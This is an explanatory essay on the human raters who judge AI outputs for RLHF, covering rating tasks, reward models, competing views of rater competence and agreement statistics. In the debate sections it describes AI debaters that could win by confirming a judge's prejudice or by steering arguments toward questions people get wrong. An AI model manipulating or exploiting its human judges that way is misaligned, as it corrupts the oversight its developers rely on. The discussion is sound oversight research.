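# The skills human raters need to judge AI outputs

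## What raters of AI outputs do and the skills involved

A rater is a person paid by a company, or asked by a researcher, to judge the output of an AI model. Researchers also use the terms "annotator" and "labeler". Developers train models on some of the raters' judgements and use others to test models, for instance to check whether a new version of a chatbot answers better than the old one.

Developers use human raters to help turn a language model into something that answers questions well. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of a text, mostly text from the web. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a large model at that stage. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida,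 a string of dates and web-page clutter. Developers can correct some of this by training the model on well-written answers. But nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers also collect people's judgements of actual answers and train the model on those. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Part of the appeal of having people rate AI answers, as Lambert explains, is that they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That is plausible as a general rule, but it assumes the rater can tell the two apart.

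### The rating tasks

Suppose a married user asks a chatbot who qualifies for a public benefit that helps with heating bills. Answer B is clear and friendly, but it gives the income limit for a couple as 24,000 dollars a year instead of 28,000 and omits the 31 October application deadline. Answer A is duller, but it includes the correct limit and the deadline. The example is adapted from one by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times, in which a chatbot explains the eligibility rules correctly but omits the deadline, and two reviewers disagree about whether to pass it.

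The most common task is to read two answers and pick the better one. A collection of such choices is called preference data. Often the rater also indicates how much better the chosen answer is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly discard this rating and train only on which answer the rater preferred. Lambert cautions that the preferred answer need not be correct. When both answers are wrong, the choice shows only which one the rater thought was less bad.

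A rater may instead score a single answer. On the 1-to-5 scale that Lambert presents, 4 means correct, clear and useful, and 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete. A rater who trusts the income limit in Answer B would give it a 4, while one who has checked the limit would give it a 2. The score alone doesn't show whether the rater checked.

Marking errors is more demanding. In a worked mathematics solution, raters may label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, judging the step itself regardless of whether the solution is heading for the right result.

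Raters may also score an output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request a museum curator might make, for five obscure artefacts to put in an exhibition. It has five hard rules and five looser principles, such as engaging language. Anyone can check that there are exactly five artefacts, but to check that each comes from a different culture and period, a rater has to know or find out where the objects come from. In training, an LLM judge (a language model in place of a human rater) often does this scoring, but people work from rubrics too. A rater named Partika, who finds work through the platform Outlier, told Nieman Lab that for a cover letter she checks that the chatbot has used the experience specified in the job description, that the grammar is correct and that the tone is suitable.

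Real jobs mix these tasks. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the same investigation, lists the steps. The contractor summarises in one sentence what the user wanted, compares four replies, and identifies at least three points where they meet or violate OpenAI's expectations for the model's behaviour. The contractor then scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing.

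These raters look at whether a reply answers the question and whether it flatters or patronises the user. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so another team probably does. They pay closer attention to medical, legal and financial replies that lack sources. Still, a Project Lily rater judging answer B could do the job as described without looking up the income limit.

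### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the training method that later chatbots built on. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for a first round of training, then ranked outputs for prompts drawn from a set of about 33,000. Ranking four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons.

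From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a model that predicts which output raters would prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a question and an answer and returns one number, the reward *r*. The link between two such numbers and a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

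If the reward model currently gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. The formula then gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5. Rewards of 12 and 11 would lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1, because only the difference matters.

Training compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the two rewards a little. If the rater overlooked the wrong limit and picked the friendlier B, the penalty is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a correction about 2.7 times as large, because the model had given B a lower probability. One label among tens of thousands has little effect, but over many raters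 the difference between the rewards moves towards the value that reproduces the split in their choices. If seven in ten pick A, that value is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85.

The formula has no term for whether 24,000 is correct, so the error lowers B's reward only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it.

In the last step, the chatbot generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. The reward model's scores replace the raters' judgment, including on questions that no rater ever saw. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth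 of GPT-3's parameters to the full GPT-3.

### Three skills

Answer B has two faults, and catching them takes more than one ability.

Noticing details is the skill of seeing the particular features and errors of an output. In this example, it means reading "24,000" as a claim that could be false and seeing that answer A gives a different figure. A rater who knows the benefit rules and thinks about applicants, but reads only for the general meaning, can miss the wrong figure because the sentence around it is fluent. She would recognise the error if a colleague pointed to it. She may well still catch the missing deadline, because she asks herself what the couple would do next.

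Technical understanding is the skill of knowing why a detail is right or wrong and how much it matters. A rater who lacks only this skill can see that the two answers give different limits but cannot tell which to believe. If he looks it up, he might find 24,000 on a government page, where it is the limit for single people, and wrongly conclude that B is correct. He would also struggle to judge how serious the error is. A limit that is 4,000 dollars too low wrongly turns away every couple in that gap, while a mistake in the scheme's official name may do no harm.

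Judging fitness for purpose is the skill of telling whether an output does what its user needs. Raters need this skill to notice the missing deadline, because B contains no false sentence about it. A rater without the skill corrects the income limit and approves the answer, much like the reviewer in Tallam's version who passes the answer because the rules are accurate. The couple then learn that they qualify, apply in November and get nothing. Omissions can easily cause false positives, in which a rater approves a faulty output.

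When comparing answers A and B, all three raters might choose A, each for an incomplete reason. The first would choose it for the deadline and the third for the limit. The second could also choose it for the deadline, without ever settling the question of the limit. A right choice in a comparison is therefore weak evidence that the rater has all three skills. Asking each rater whether B is acceptable on its own and what needs fixing reveals the gaps.

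These skills overlap more than the example suggests. Knowing that benefits tend to have deadlines is subject knowledge, and it helps a rater see that one is missing. Even so, different people can have different skills. Tallam thinks that a department official knows whether an answer quotes a rule accurately, that a citizen knows whether the instructions are possible to follow, and that neither can replace the other.

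### Diligence and values

A rater who has all these skills but lacks the diligence to read the answer can still return a worthless judgement. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT material reportedly lost their jobs in September 2026 for using AI tools to do the work. Their dismissal does not show whether they could have judged the replies themselves.

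Working conditions also affect ratings. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications freelancer, identified as Victoria, who was working for a leading AI lab when the client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A rater who skims to meet such a deadline will miss the same income limit as a rater who cannot spot it, and the preference data will look identical. More time would help the first rater but do little for the second, so studies of rater skill need some check on whether people were trying.

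Raters' values, meaning what they want from an answer, are a separate matter. Two raters may agree on every fact in two accurate replies and still disagree about which is better because one likes brevity and the other likes warmth, without either being mistaken. Tallam gives the example of a customer service bot that could either offer a refund at once or push the customer towards troubleshooting. If raters disagree about that choice, Tallam argues, the institution should decide, because it is a matter of business policy that contractors should not settle by majority vote.

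Developers try to fix such choices in advance through instructions. Under Project Lily's guidelines, raters mark down emojis, flattery and any claim by ChatGPT to personal experience. But one reviewer on the project complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, which may cause some of the inconsistency between raters. Lambert treats it as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to broader human values. Disagreement between two raters therefore does not by itself show that either lacks skill.

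### Who the raters are in 2026

Forty contractors were enough for InstructGPT, but hundreds of thousands of people now do AI training work, including rating, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Raters range from crowd raters, whom companies recruit without requiring professional knowledge of the output's subject, to experts, who have professional training or practice in that subject.

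Pay roughly indicates the range of skills involved. Partika earns 17 to 20 dollars an hour on most Outlier projects, where the chats she rates often cover literature, mathematics and health. A British worker in AlgorithmWatch's account started at 15 dollars an hour, but a quarter of his hours were unpaid because the company did not count time spent learning the task. Project Lily pays over 50 dollars an hour. Mercor, which recruits raters for AI developers, pays an average of 105 dollars an hour according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and up to 350 for psychiatric expertise. Mercor also hires "generalists" at 50 dollars an hour to look for errors in AI search output. Its requirements for them include a "quality-obsessed mindset" and strong writing and reasoning, so it is in effect selecting for attention to detail without requiring a particular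 profession.

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, is one of tens of thousands of experts who work with Mercor. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how she draws on cases from her own practice and asks the model questions as both a patient and a doctor would. Mercor's experts grade the responses with a rubric they write after consulting others in their field. Chiao steps in when something in a response does not make sense or seems to her misleading, unsafe or alarmist. Deciding whether a response is alarmist is partly a judgement about the reader, since a response can alarm a parent needlessly without containing a false statement.

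Ordinary users also act as unpaid raters whenever they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies a chatbot shows side by side. LLM judges now do much of the routine rating. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Companies still pay people, and he reports that the leading developers regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

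AI developers disclose little about the people who rate their models' outputs. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation for six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. He found that the developers are mostly open about the form of the rating task but give few details about how they select and train raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

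## Four views of who is competent to rate

The simplest view of rater competence is that a good rater answers as the AI's designers would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this "extension", because raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. He cites InstructGPT as an example, since OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers.

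But someone at the developer still has to know whether 24,000 dollars is the right income limit. Coyne points out that if the designers want correct answers, they should select raters who can tell what is correct, whether or not those raters resemble the designers. Researchers and companies disagree about who those raters are. Some favour ordinary users, and others favour experts in the subject. A third group looks for people who judge arguments well whatever the subject. A fourth thinks someone should show that the ratings measure something stable before anyone asks who rates well.

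### Ordinary users as the standard

On this view, a rating should measure users' satisfaction, because a chatbot exists to serve them. LMArena, a company that began as a research project at UC Berkeley, runs a public website based on this principle. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models using these votes. The company argues that everyone should be able to contribute because human preferences are subjective and diverse.

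LMArena's voters also have an advantage over hired raters because they judge answers to their own questions. The married applicant who asks about help with heating bills knows whether she wanted a quick yes or no or a list of the documents to send, while a contractor reading her conversation has to guess. The voters are unpaid and can skip a vote when they are unsure, so they have little reason to click at random. LMArena has a commercial interest in this argument, since its business depends on user votes being worth something. The applicant may also not notice if an answer gives the wrong income limit, since she asked because she didn't know it.

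There is also a political case for using ordinary people as raters. Some questions have no answer independent of what people think, such as whether it is offensive for a chatbot to repeat a swear word from a popular song. Coyne compares raters on such questions to poll respondents, whose only necessary qualification is belonging to a representative sample. On politically contested questions, he argues that a panel of raters could act as a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act on them even if it disagrees. The panel's authority would come from who its members are, and they wouldn't have to show that their answer was correct.

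Coyne requires that the panel be a random or representative selection of the population and that the developer agree to give it this authority. Forty contractors chosen by OpenAI don't meet the first condition, and neither do volunteers on a website, so his argument gives more support to rater pools that developers could recruit than to the ones they have.

The statistical case is that individual mistakes matter little when there are many raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic let crowd raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset. They did not expect the raters to do much fact-checking.

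Condorcet's jury theorem shows why taking a majority vote among raters might work. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better answer and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three raters is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Developers often pay for only one judgement per comparison, but training the reward model on many similar comparisons has a similar effect. Suppose every attentive rater prefers answer A, which gives the correct limit and the deadline, and one rater in five clicks at random. Raters still choose A in 90% of the comparisons, and its reward settles about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) above the other answer's. Random carelessness makes this difference smaller than it should be, but the right answer still gets the higher reward.

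The statistical case depends on whether raters' errors are random or shared. If six in ten overlook the wrong limit and choose B because it is friendlier, the difference settles at about 0.4 in B's favour, and hiring more such raters only makes the estimate of that wrong value more precise. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research paper behind LMArena's website, reports that the crowd's votes are highly consistent with expert evaluations. If that held for every subject, developers would gain little from paying experts to make the same comparisons.

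### Subject experts

The main argument for using experts is that raters can't mark down errors they don't recognise. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, argue that people without training in a subject can't be relied on to judge whether an answer about it is correct. Giving them source documents doesn't solve the problem, because they would still have to understand the documents and judge their relevance. For example, a rater might misread a government page on income limits.

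Such raters still have to choose, so they rely on features they can assess, such as whether an answer is short and contains specific details. This is reasonable, but it can lead them to favor a wrong answer because it is precise.

Two cases from Xu and colleagues show what an expert adds. In one, an expert caught a false claim that blood thinners break clots down, in an answer about whether the body absorbs all blood clots. In the other, an expert compared two answers about why people go bald on top of the head and not at the sides. The expert preferred the one with hormonal and environmental causes to the one with a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics. A lay reader could perhaps have looked up the claim about blood thinners, but seems less likely to have noticed that genetics was missing.

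In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) draw on research on expertise to argue that experts attend to a problem's underlying structure, while beginners attend to its surface. A beginner judging a chatbot's medical advice may focus on its tone or length. A clinician checks whether the advice conveys the right urgency, separates established treatments from disputed ones and matches its confidence to the evidence. If this is correct, telling lay raters to read more carefully won't help much, because what people notice depends partly on what they know. The argument comes from Forum AI, a company that builds evaluation systems around panels of experts, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer.

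Following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, Goldfarb and colleagues say that expert intuition is valid only where a field has regularities and practitioners get enough practice with feedback to learn them. Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but people who predict politics decades ahead rarely get such feedback, and their expertise tends to be unreliable. Goldfarb and colleagues also consider subject knowledge necessary but not sufficient. They want raters who can separate evidence from interpretation and notice unstated assumptions in a plausible answer, and they prefer candidates whose ordinary work exposes their conclusions to challenge.

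Experience with machine translation suggests that the need for experts grows as AI improves. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, note that the studies supporting crowd raters tested older translation systems, and that their findings may not apply to better ones. Most bilingual readers can spot a bad translation, but those without a translator's training may miss subtle faults. Similarly, agreement between crowds and experts on the chatbots of 2024 is weak evidence that they will agree on those of 2026.

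*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) presents close to the strongest possible version of the expert view. It describes experts as essential for judging answers to scholarly questions, and reports a study of how researchers assess answers about their own papers.

The main objection to relying on expert raters is that the expert is usually not the person who needs the answer, as Tallam's contrast between the official and the citizen suggests. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes a partial compromise, a ranking the company added in November 2025 that uses only the hardest questions from expert users. These voters still judge answers to their own questions, but they know the field. The ranking leaves out laypeople with hard questions, who may be the users most at risk from a wrong answer.

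### Judging as a general ability

Some questions require more knowledge than any one expert has. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and judging an advanced AI system's answer may require knowledge that no person has. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) addresses this problem by suggesting that the ability to judge arguments might be separate from knowledge of the subject, and that researchers might be able to find people who are unusually good at judging arguments.

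In a training method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to see that the reply answers the objection, and to check it if she doubts it, but she doesn't need any prior knowledge of passport services.

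Whether debate produces honest systems depends on the judge. A debater can win by pointing out the judge's prejudice if she is willing to drop it, but if she likes to hear it confirmed, a debater can win by confirming it, and training will encourage debaters to do so. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that makes good judging better and bad judging worse. They suggest that debate may work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

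They presented the threshold as an intuition. It could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many, or there could be a wide middle range where the outcome is unclear. They also did not know whether people in general were above it. For majority votes, Condorcet's theorem gives an exact threshold of one half. When each of 101 independent raters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

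Irving and Askell took hope from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events much better than their peers and better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years. Their success could be traced to particular methods and habits of thought, and they did better with practice and in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there a year or two later. Irving and Askell thought that, in the best case, researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

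The analogy also supports Irving and Askell's distinction between judging ability and knowledge. A cardiologist's knowledge is of little use in a dispute about tax law, but the habit of asking whether a reply meets an objection might be useful in both fields. They cite evidence that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, and that professional political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. But they don't dismiss expertise, and also cite evidence that expertise in a field reduces bias.

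Most of their paper sets out questions for researchers to answer, such as how well a randomly chosen person judges without training, and whether anyone can tell good judges from bad. To filter out bad judges, a developer could compare a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Ideally the filter would work without an answer key, because debate is meant for questions that have none, but researchers would need a key to test the filter. Bai and colleagues later used a filter of this kind at Anthropic. They spot-checked crowd raters' writing because they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with a model also judge its answers better.

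Irving and Askell also asked whether judging ability transfers from one subject to another. Their proposal depends most on this, because a developer could test judges only on questions with known answers and would have to trust them on the rest. They also wanted to know whether practice, peer review or lessons in analysing arguments improve judges, which kinds of question people answer most reliably, and whether teams do better than individuals.

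To study this, they proposed having two experts debate a question with a known answer in front of a layperson, with one expert lying. They tried it informally on theoretical computer science. In one debate the lay judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and both that judge and all the laypeople who later read the transcript identified the honest expert. Two informal trials prove little, but they suggest that some apparently poor judging comes from how the task is set up.

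The comparison with forecasting has weaknesses. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are a small minority of a group of volunteers and earned the title through scored results on narrowly defined questions. Most chatbot answers are never scored against an outcome the way an election forecast is. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) supports half of the analogy by noting that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, but it also stresses that superforecasters are rare. Their rarity is a problem for developers, because Irving and Askell themselves thought that training an advanced system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people.

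Irving has since focused more on handling judges' errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. In Irving's version of debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of the questions. Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds whichever answers Bob changes, so no conclusion depends on a few human judgements that might be wrong.

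But ε depends on which questions one counts. Suppose people are wrong about one everyday question in a hundred. Irving warns that debaters trained to win could steer the argument towards such questions, and the human would then be wrong most of the time. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Someone replied with a suggestion to give some of the questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, which would again use subject knowledge to check judging ability.

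The 2019 questions remain on the institute's agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' verdicts or let raters discuss an answer before they score it. Recchia and colleagues hoped, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), to learn from the methods of the most successful judges and train models to imitate them. Irving is less hopeful about human judgement in at least one area in a more recent paper he co-wrote with Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that research on making AI safe involves many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

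### Validity first

The arguments for users, experts and superjudges all assume that a rating records what the rater really thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that developers should check this assumption before deciding whose ratings to use or how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, which has found several ways an answer can mean less than it seems to.

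People sometimes answer without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. A rater who has to score a chatbot's routine "hello" out of 100 may have no opinion of it, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that one rater gave the same greeting very different scores on different occasions.

In other cases people form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same. A rater who has no settled view of a neutral answer to a political question may sincerely find it balanced one day and evasive the next.

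Raters can also interpret the same criterion differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. Developers searching for superjudges may therefore choose raters who are reliable, careful and well informed, but who judge a different quality from the one the developers had in mind.

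Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people are making up their minds on the spot, and rewrite the instructions where raters understand a word differently. Hiring more raters, or better-qualified ones, would do none of this. The researchers accept that the usual assumptions are reasonable when raters share an understanding of the task, have stable views and can express them through the rating form. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably meet these conditions. The researchers are concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

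Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters tended to judge content as less harmful. Averaging would not remove a bias in one direction, so a defender of crowd ratings couldn't dismiss the inconsistency as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting those raters would produce a better reward model, so the practical importance of their objection is still uncertain.

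Experts may not share a standard either. Xu and colleagues argue that when two experts prefer different answers, neither has necessarily made a mistake, because one may care more about completeness and the other about clarity. Goldfarb and colleagues allow for what they call "reasonable pluralism". They refer such disputes to a larger group of experts and, if that group can't agree, take a majority vote. The vote gives a developer a label to train on, but the label doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

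Coyne thinks much of the confusion comes from asking raters for several things at once. OpenAI told its contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater can't tell from that whether to apply company policy, public opinion or her own judgement. He recommends splitting the task so that raters with relevant knowledge judge whether a medication dose is correct, a representative sample judges whether a joke is offensive, and the developer decides whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

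This is the most promising way to reconcile the views, since each seems right about some qualities of an answer and wrong about others. But a model gives one answer at a time, so someone has to decide between clarity and accuracy when the clearest wording is slightly inaccurate. Coyne acknowledges that this again raises the choice between users, experts and developers.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over questions that researchers can test, such as whether raters notice errors at all, whether they miss them at random or all miss the same ones, and whether those who miss an error lack knowledge or only time. Irving and Askell's proposal works only if at least some people can judge well outside their own field.

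It is harder to test whose purpose should count. An experiment can show that patients and clinicians prefer different answers, but not whose preference a health chatbot should follow. If clinicians disagree with each other, a developer who decides to follow clinicians still has to choose which ones.

Even a large gap between crowd raters and experts might matter little in practice. The two groups could disagree about many individual answers and still produce reward models that train much the same chatbot, in which case the cheaper crowd raters would be good enough. And if a short course, a good rubric or an AI assistant lets ordinary raters catch what experts catch, developers can shift some of their attention from choosing raters to preparing them.

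## How a rater's competence is measured

A developer has to measure how well raters judge in order to choose good ones or find out whether a course has improved them. The simplest way is to compare a rater's verdicts with those of someone the developer trusts. In OpenAI's early work on human feedback, the researchers filled that role.

### Agreement with researchers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters from the company Scale AI to choose the best of four texts. They gave Scale instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Raters and researchers made the same choice 38% of the time when picking the most positive continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when picking a summary of a post on the forum Reddit. Random guessing would give 25% agreement, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

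The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained on the summary choices learned to copy whole sentences from the original, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspect that some raters looked for copying because it is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate. Copied summaries did tend to be accurate. The researchers found that 26 of the model's 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of its 30 news summaries contained only what the original supported. But the researchers wanted summaries that were good overall, and nobody had told the raters to mark copying down, so the raters seem to have judged accuracy instead.

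Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, managed their raters much more closely. They trained the raters on the task, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, showed them cases of disagreement and dismissed the weakest. When choosing between two summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

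The researchers' disagreements limit how high any rater can score on this measure. If every comparison has a right answer and researchers make mistakes independently, two researchers who are each right 84% of the time will agree on about 73% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16²). Even a rater who never made a mistake would match a researcher only 84% of the time, so a score of 77% should be compared with 84% rather than 100%.

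Agreement also depended on the rater and the material. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had overlooked, or one may have deferred to the other.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them as raters for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged text that was toxic, sexual, political or otherwise sensitive, and ranked several outputs by quality. The researchers compared the results with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cutoffs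 of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average score of 6 for the replies, but used their judgement to make the final choice.

This test selected for tact more than for accuracy. Flagging requires a rater to notice certain details, and writing a good reply requires some sense of what the user needs. Factual errors may have come up in the ranking part, but candidates never had to find an error and explain it.

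OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. These untested raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested raters. The figures are not evidence that the tested raters judged better. They don't make the test useless either, because it measured agreement with researchers, and people alert to different kinds of offence may well disagree more among themselves.

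Much less is public about screening in 2025 and 2026. Chalkidis's review of six model families found few details, and Mercor's requirements for generalists describe a mindset rather than a test score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (2026) that raters commonly come from crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or from annotation companies that recruit subject experts for temporary projects. By contrast, they write, companies that mark school and university tests use very large pools of trained raters, many of whom make a career of it. They add that AI projects often track raters only with basic agreement statistics, which give a supervisor little idea of what to correct.

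### Correcting agreement for chance

The 46% of 2019 and the 77% of 2020 are not comparable as they stand, because it is easier to agree by luck on two options than on four. Kappa is a statistic that removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If judges pick every option equally often, chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two. With four options, the raters' 46% becomes (0.46 - 0.25)/0.75, or 0.28, and their 38% becomes 0.17. With two options, the 77% becomes 0.54. The researchers' agreement with each other is nearly the same in both projects, at 0.47 and 0.46. The projects differed in other ways, but this rough calculation suggests that the raters had improved and that the task had not simply become easier.

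Judges rarely use all the options equally often, so chance agreement usually has to be calculated from how often each judge picks each option. Suppose a benefits official and a rater each decide whether 100 chatbot answers about benefits are acceptable.

| | Official accepts | Official rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Rater rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

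Suppose a rater and an official judge the same 100 answers and agree on 85. The rater accepts 90 answers and the official accepts 85. If they decided independently, they would both accept 76.5% of answers (0.9 × 0.85) and both reject 1.5% (0.1 × 0.15), so they would agree on 78% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 - 0.78)/(1 - 0.78), or about 0.32. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would also agree with the official on 85 answers, but would have a kappa of 0.

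A developer who wants to know whether raters catch errors should ask for their false positive rate, which is more useful than either number. In the table, the official rejected 15 answers and the rater approved 10 of them, a false positive rate of two in three.

Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are faulty, so it can change even when the rater's skill doesn't. If only 2 of the 100 answers were faulty, and the rater caught faults and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, agreement would rise to 93% and kappa would fall to about 0.13.

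Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed scores from Stiennon and colleagues' project, in which fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Researchers often measure agreement between such scores with a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Two raters gave exactly the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, yet the weighted kappa was only 0.50. It was 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to lopsided scores, since most raters gave a great many 7s. When two raters both give a 7, the summary may be excellent, or neither rater may be able to tell a 5 from a 7.

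### Gold items

A gold item is a test question with a known answer. Developers can use gold items to screen candidates, or mix them in with ordinary work so that raters don't know which questions are tests. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar method. They drew between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, which had no fixed answer key but let them compare raters on the same material. Most batches also compared the same model's summaries with human-written ones. A change in how often raters preferred one over the other would have shown that their standards were drifting, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

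Short tests misjudge many raters. Suppose a developer asks 20 gold questions and sets the pass mark at 75%. A rater who is right 70% of the time in the long run still has a 42% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing. With 100 questions, these chances fall to about 16% and 9%, but someone has to write and check all 100 and replace them once raters begin to recognise them.

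The test also needs a correct answer key. If the person who wrote the key for the heating benefit took 24,000 dollars from the page for single people, the test would fail the raters who knew the right limit. Keys are easiest to write for questions whose answers someone can look up. Irving and Askell's question about transfer is whether raters do as well on other questions.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

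When there is no answer key, agreement among raters still gives some information about their competence. Suppose Ines, Karl and Petra each judge several hundred answers as acceptable or faulty. Ines and Karl agree on 74% of them, but Petra agrees with Ines on only 58% and with Karl on 56%, so she looks like the weakest of the three.

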